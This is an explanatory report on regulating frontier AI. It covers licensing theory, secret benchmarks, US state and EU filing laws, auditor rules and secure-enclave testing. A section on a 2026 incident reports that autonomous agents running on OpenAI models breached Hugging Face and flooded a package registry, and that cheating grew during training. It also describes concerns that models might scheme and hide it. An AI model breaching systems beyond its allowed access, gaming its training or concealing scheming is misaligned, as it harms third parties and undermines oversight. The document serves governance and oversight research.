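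The paper's main theorem identifies which requirements a regulator can enforce in this way. A provider's type here is its *evidence distribution*, the probability of each possible test result. The regulator can design licences that attract all compliant providers and keep out all non-compliant ones exactly when the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. Convex means that any random mix of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant, and closed means that the set includes its boundary.

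Suppose the regulator requires a model to be right more than 75% of the time for each of two groups of users. One model is right 95% of the time for the first group and 65% for the second, and another has these figures reversed. Both fail. But a provider that mixes them, picking one at random for each query, is right 80% of the time for both groups, so it complies.

On any licence, the mix earns the average of what its two models would earn separately. If the mix's expected earnings are 31, more than the fee of 30, at least one of the models has expected earnings of 31 or more by itself, so its provider will enter the market too. No menu of licences, however long, can let in the mix and keep out both models.

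Conversely, suppose the set is closed and convex. A standard result in geometry then lets the regulator draw a straight boundary between the set and any given compliant provider. The regulator can turn this boundary into a licence that earns more than the fee, on average, only on that provider's side.

The theorem is a problem for checklists because a provider that fails any one requirement is non-compliant, and the set of such providers is usually not convex. The regulator can treat every mix of non-compliant systems as non-compliant, but this shuts out some providers that meet the requirements. It can instead replace the separate requirements with one on a weighted average across groups, but then a good result for one group can offset a bad result for another.

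In the first of the paper's three experiments, a regulator prohibited three distributions over three possible results and tested each provider against them one at a time. A provider that mixed the three equally got a licence because its data looked different from each of them. It did not get one when the regulator tested against all possible mixes of the three.

The second experiment used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. An ordinary model often did this, and a second model was trained in a way that made it less likely. After 300 samples were used to set up the test, the second model's licence grew to the cap of 250, while the ordinary model never recovered its fee of 15. The difference came mostly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

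The third experiment simulated a fairness rule that limited the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions to 0.6. Providers began to enter only when their gap was down to about 0.45, so some compliant providers stayed out. This happened because the regulator's measure overstates the gap, averaging 0.58 when the true gap is 0.5.

These results assume that providers know how their systems perform and care only about average profit, and that the regulator's data are a fair sample. If providers could choose which results to submit, an unsafe model's data would look like a safe model's, and the fee would no longer keep it out.

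### Keeping the questions secret

A developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model for them and neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, studies an evaluator that wants models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks, while the developer may know others. The paper proves that an evaluator that announces a fixed set of tasks can't guarantee the best model for society, because the developer has no reason to work on anything outside the set.

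The evaluator can do better by drawing a task at random from its collection and keeping the collection secret. The developer then prepares for everything it thinks the evaluator might test, which may include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, but it will still prepare narrowly if it thinks the collection is narrow. The resulting loss to society is at most 4Bd, where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. The number d, between 0 and 1, measures how far the developer's guess about the test differs from what matters to society. Since the loss can't exceed B anyway, this guarantee is useful only when d is below ¼.

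Secrecy also becomes less effective as developers see more tasks. After a developer has seen m tasks from a universe of N, the bound on the loss is 4B × m/(m + N), if the developer starts with the right beliefs. With 400 tasks in total, this bound is useful until the developer has seen about 133 of them. An evaluator that reveals one task per round reaches that point after 133 rounds, and one that reveals 32 reaches it in the fifth round. But a score based on a single task has a standard deviation more than five times that of a score based on 32, so using fewer tasks to protect the questions makes lucky passes more common.

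The evaluator can counter the leaks by looking for gaps in its collection, for example by checking reports of incidents that its tests failed to predict, and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with skills estimated from 48 AI systems' answers to a large set of exam questions. Their simulated evaluator knew 90 of 400 tasks. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its collection, and grew faster if it revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and rarely update them, which Truong and colleagues describe as the default for many benchmarks.

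The simulation assumes that developers respond as the theory predicts, and adding tasks may be slower in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. They also acknowledge that private benchmarks can be harder for the public to audit. A regulator could publish retired questions so that outsiders could check the scoring, but each one would also help developers guess the next ones.

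## What AI developers must file and what regulators can demand

A regulator that keeps its test questions secret and counts every run will still learn little unless developers have to hand over the results. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on what developers of frontier AI must file, and the European Union's AI Act also covered these developers. These laws require similar reports. They differ more in who can ask for the evidence behind a report and in the penalties for a false or incomplete one.

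### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a *framework* describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

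Developers must also send two kinds of report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The first is a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models. The second is a notice of each "critical safety incident", due within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

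Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

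New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires similar filings. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced in December 2025 that developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical.

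Illinois passed its version, SB 315, in July 2026. It has the same fines as New York's, and most of it also takes effect in January 2027. According to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2028, large developers must also have a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this audit a significant new requirement, because the earlier laws rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

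The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor can see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, and that its pay can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state, according to a fact sheet from the government software supplier Carahsoft.

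### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two acts about the people who audit AI. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge a market rate to the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the findings. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it.

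The second act, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to join a state registry first, starting in 2029. Registered auditors must keep the documentation behind their findings for at least ten years and disclose in their reports any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the registry.

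The statement about gaps is useful because it reveals omissions, much as the sequence numbers on laboratory reports did. If a developer refuses to open its incident log, the auditor must mention the refusal in its report. But the auditor gives that report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require the developer to pass it on. The auditor also can't mention a log it doesn't know exists.

### What Brussels can ask for

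Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested it. Article 91 lets the European Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface, or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

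Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a safety report on each such model before putting it on the market, and keep their documentation for ten years afterwards. The code and the European Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) describes them as the most authoritative reading of the act short of a court ruling.

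Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, for sending incorrect, incomplete or misleading information or for refusing access to its model. It has had this power since August 2026. Under Article 93, it can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

### A voluntary accord

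The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies will supervise themselves, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that withholds records from its auditor breaks its promise under the accord but does not break the law.

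| Regime | What the developer files | Who can demand proof | Records | Largest penalty for a bad file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, model reports, internal-use summaries, incident notices | Nobody under the act itself | Full text of redacted documents, 5 years | $1 million per violation |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing new | An auditor, if the developer hires one | Auditor's documentation, 10 years | None for the developer |
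| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as under SB 53 | No required auditor | Close to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus an annual audit report from 2028 | The independent auditor | Close to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model reports and incident reports, with documentation on request | The Commission and its AI Office | Technical documentation, 10 years under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
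| White House accord | Nothing that the law requires | An auditor, if the company cooperates | No legal duty | None |

### Applying the theory

The drafters of these laws did not have mechanism design in mind, so the readings below are inferences from the legal texts and the earlier theorems, not legal opinions.

Under the state laws, hardly any decision depends on what a developer files. A developer in California doesn't need a licence, so it doesn't have to delay a model's release because of an alarming assessment. The only direct consequence is a fine for a deficient filing. In the terms of the first section, these are close to reporting-only rules, with a penalty for lying. Their main value is that officials, customers and journalists can act on what they read, although none of them has committed to a rule for doing so.

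Any developer can write the summary that a safer developer would have written, so deterring false summaries depends mostly on the penalty. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. Suppose a false summary brings in $50 million of business. SB 53 gives the state no power to take that money back, so a developer that pays the maximum penalty for one violation is still $49 million ahead, and even certain detection wouldn't deter it. The Attorney General could treat several false statements as separate violations, but would need at least 50 of them to cancel the gain.

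The maximum European fine rises with turnover, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If a lie earned that provider €50 million, and it kept the money even when caught, the Commission would have to catch only one such lie in twelve to deter lying, according to the inspection formula. This assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine each time.

An American developer may well fear lost customers and shareholder lawsuits more than the state's fine. But those also depend on somebody discovering the lie, and SB 53's best tool for that is probably its protection for whistleblowers. A developer may not punish safety staff who tell the Attorney General about a serious danger or a violation, and a large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel. In the earlier example, developers could make only one edit to their files because a bigger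 change needed too many people to keep quiet. Protecting whistleblowers makes it harder for developers to count on that silence.

Omission is easier than lying. A developer has to describe its redactions, so readers can tell that something was removed. It must also send California a summary of any assessment of internal use that it conducts, but it largely decides how many to conduct. The Institute for Law and AI notes that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly. The same problem appears in the section on control over documents, where a developer gained as much by never creating a log as by hiding it.

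The developer's framework limits this somewhat. If the developer commits to monthly assessments in its framework, skipping one violates the act. However, the developer writes the framework and can make its commitments vague, which makes them harder to violate.

So an honest developer in California can have a very thin file, and the weakest-evidence-type condition probably holds. A power to refuse thin files would then only shut out developers that had obeyed the law. From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to obtain a report from an independent auditor, so every honest one will have something to show. A missing report will be a violation rather than an omission that could have an innocent explanation, though the fine is still at most $3 million.

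An auditor who may ask for whatever is reasonably necessary also has some control over the evidence, so the developer can't satisfy the auditor by handing over only the most favorable documents. But the audit checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether its AI is safe. If the developer followed a weak framework, the auditor still has to report compliance.

A request under Article 91 of the AI Act resembles control over evidence even more closely. The Commission can name a document and fine a provider that fails to produce it. But the Commission needs some idea of which documents exist, and a provider cannot produce the results of a test that was never run. Article 92 partly addresses these limits by letting the AI Office run the test.

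| | California and New York | Illinois from 2028 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer omit records? | Yes | Less easily, since an auditor can ask for them | Until the Commission asks |
| Can it add false ones? | Yes, at the risk of a small fine | Less easily | Yes, at the risk of a large fine |
| Can an honest file be thin? | Yes | Not without an audit report | Not if the required documentation exists |
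| Is there a common worst outcome? | Only a small fine | Only a small fine | A large fine or withdrawal of the model |
| Can anyone insist on a particular document? | Not under these acts | The auditor | The Commission |
| Has the regulator committed to a rule? | No | Only the timing of audits is fixed | No |

Withdrawal from the market is similar to the suspension that discouraged firms from submitting empty files in the earlier examples, and it has the same weaknesses. The Commission also hasn't promised to use it.

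The voluntary parts of California's system allow a different kind of selection. Under SB 813, a developer could hire three verification organisations and advertise only the most favourable report, which is another case of the best-of-many problem. The annual reports that these organisations send to the state cover their methods and funding, not what they found at each company. A plaintiff might obtain the other two reports in a lawsuit, but the public probably wouldn't see them.

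### Who disclosed the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents responsible had been running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, as part of an internal evaluation.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report this to any American state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in all three state laws. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

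The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think each condition is arguable. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may simply have used every means available. The evaluation tested cyber skills and wasn't designed to elicit deception. The increase in catastrophic risk is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the harm fell far short of the mass casualties or damage that the laws describe.

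A developer must report only if all the conditions hold. If its lawyers gave each of three conditions an independent 60% chance of holding, they would put the chance of a duty to report at 22%. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that judging these conditions requires facts that often come out only in an investigation, which the report is supposed to start.

Even when California requires a report, the developer has to state only when the incident happened, why it must be reported, what happened in brief, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave open, including how the developer detected the breach, how long that took, and whether it had seen warning signs.

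European law was no clearer, because the AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but its definition was written for AI systems, not for the models inside them. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law and AI thinks only harm to property could plausibly apply here, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI would have had nothing to report.

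The Commission's guidelines avoid this result by adding serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model. The institute agrees with this addition because reporting is meant to keep regulators informed. It also argues that the model can be either the attacker or the target in such a breach, since one of the guidelines' examples is a model that copies itself to an outside system.

It was also unclear whether the act covered the unreleased model, because the act applies mainly to models on the European market and OpenAI didn't intend to sell this one. But GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The institute argues that Sol's involvement could bring the incident within the act, and that a useful report would then have to cover the unreleased model as well. If the unreleased model had acted alone, there might have been no duty to report.

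OpenAI did tell the AI Office about this incident, but it did not report an earlier one, in May 2026, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. It hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute suggests that the law's uncertain scope may partly explain this. That uncertainty lets developers claim to have complied whether or not they file a report.

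In this case the victim, Hugging Face, also had its own records. It publicly disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI supplied the rest. A developer probably gains less from silence when another company holds part of the evidence, but an incident that stays inside one developer's network leaves no outside record.

### What the outside investigators saw

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review by Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk on 26 August. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what the agents had written to one another.

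OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed in July that the review would not cover how the behaviour arose during training, so outsiders checked the transcripts but not the training records. OpenAI published its own account of the training the same day. It reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, and that training had then reinforced it. The admission was damaging and went well beyond anything that American law clearly required. Michael Chen, an adviser to California's Office of Emergency Services, called for an outside investigation of the training findings as well.

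The incident has already led to proposals for new law. A California executive order asks a state agency to recommend a better definition of reportable incidents, including loss of control. The Institute for Law and AI proposes basing reports on observable events instead of judgements about risk. Developers would have to report, for example, a model circumventing their controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, even if it caused no harm.

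It would also let the state compel records and testimony, and require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, which would discourage them from failing to look. However strict the reporting duty is, a developer with no incidents can't prove that it had none, because a developer that failed to notice an incident would also file an empty report. An inspector can at least check whether a detection system exists and works.

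A gentler option is to reward disclosure. Under the Code of Practice, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The institute suggests going further, with a safe harbour like aviation's that would protect companies from sanctions for what they report. But once a company has confessed, the regulator is tempted to punish it (see the section on commitment), so developers would need good reason to trust the promise of protection.

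### How much an auditor should see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels that would show outsiders how much to rely on an audit. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, but don't consider the top two feasible yet.

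A higher-level audit leaves a developer fewer ways to pass as another type. An auditor who sees only a summary can't tell an honest developer from one that dropped its worst results. If the auditor can also interview staff and inspect records of computing use, a missing experiment may show up. At the fourth level, a developer would have almost no way to pass as another type.

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the models a company uses only internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when they stop being true. An audit of one model shouldn't count as an audit of the version that replaces it a month later.

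Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine the training process. According to MINT Lab, Apollo argues that a model might develop a tendency to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it, so tests of the finished model would miss it. Apollo describes giving outsiders access to intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. Those records would show whether engineers had removed a problem or only trained the model to produce more reassuring reasoning. Apollo expects this to cause little delay, because the assessment could run alongside training.

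### Testing a model without showing the questions

In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, reported on a pilot in which Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the test questions. The questions came from an unused part of a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

Normally an evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but developers almost never do. In the pilot, both sides put their encrypted material into a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. They first agreed on the code that would run there. The hardware then produced a signed record of that code, so each side could check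 that nobody had swapped it.

Some of the code contained trade secrets, so the designers let each side hide parts of its code but limited what those parts could do, in particular by blocking their network access. An evaluator could then approve code it couldn't read without worrying that the code would leak the evaluator's questions.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Some of Google's code couldn't be inspected or limited in this way, which AVERI accepted. Google's own services also signed and checked the record of what ran, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was small enough to fit on one chip, while larger models need many.

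If these problems can be solved, the method would prevent a developer from training for the questions and let an evaluator reuse them without revealing them. It would not stop a developer from withholding a bad result. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a score. A regulator would need a right to receive the result directly and would need to know that the model in the enclave was the one customers use.

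### Objections to deeper access

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A detailed record of a dangerous test could help a criminal, and a competitor could learn a lot from training logs. Brundage and colleagues accept this but argue that it favors auditing, since an auditor can examine what the public shouldn't see. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. The argument is weaker for a regulator that wants to check the auditor's work, because each additional reader could leak the information.

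Cost is harder to judge, because few deep audits have taken place. The enclave in the pilot added less than 5% to the computing bill, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. Some of that expense should fall as contracts become standard. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill, reported that the registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The price of an audit is unlikely to be the main worry for a developer with revenue in the billions. Delay and staff time may matter more. Arnold and Llerena would reduce both by letting a company send a simple notice during an emergency and the details afterward.

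Another objection is that nobody yet knows what a good AI audit looks like. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 for this reason, warning that a registry without clear standards would lead to unreliable audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. The worry is fair, and SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the state to develop criteria with outside experts. Those criteria are due by 2028, the year Illinois developers need their first audits, so the early audits may well have to be done without settled standards.

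I think the most serious objection is that developers will choose and pay their auditors. The new laws forbid fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor also wants next year's contract. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep a satisfied client for five years in total. After the first audit, it has $8 million of future fees at stake, even if every fee complies with the law. The Gujarat experiment removed this incentive to please the client by assigning auditors randomly and paying them from a central fund.

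Brundage has suggested paying for audits from a pooled industry fund, or letting companies pay but not choose their auditor. AVERI doesn't take money from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would help only if the companies it supervised didn't gain control of it.

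Jobs can influence auditors as much as fees can. AB 1405 bars an auditor's staff from negotiating for a job with the developer during an audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that ban. It kept a rule that people who move from a developer to an auditor can't audit work they had a major part in at the developer within the previous 12 months. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions.

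### Evidence that developers chose to share

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to calls for governments to wait for stronger evidence before regulating AI at all. It argues that the evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers could have learned from a report, but Microsoft had little reason to publicize its mistakes.

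The earlier model, in which developers may or may not have a test, shows how large this bias can be. True quality averaged 0.5. When 90% of developers had a test, those with results below 0.24 hid them, so the published results averaged 0.62. An official who averaged every published result would overestimate the industry's average quality by almost a quarter, even though every result was genuine, and publishing more results of the same kind wouldn't reduce the error.

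Casper and colleagues add that AI companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study the risks. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation by stressing scientific doubt. The comparison seems unfair to people who sincerely doubt that AI is dangerous, and Casper and colleagues warn against lumping together everyone who asks for evidence. But their point about incentives doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. If a government acts only on proof of danger, and the companies hold most of that proof, a company can delay regulation by withholding it.

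One proposal is to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document risks and report incidents, and to decide about stricter limits later. Missing evidence doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and a biased record could still be accurate about a particular model. But many who want a high standard of proof want it for measures that commit a government heavily. Requiring developers to keep test records and show them on request is a much smaller commitment, and without that requirement a government may never get the proof it is supposed to have before adopting stricter measures.
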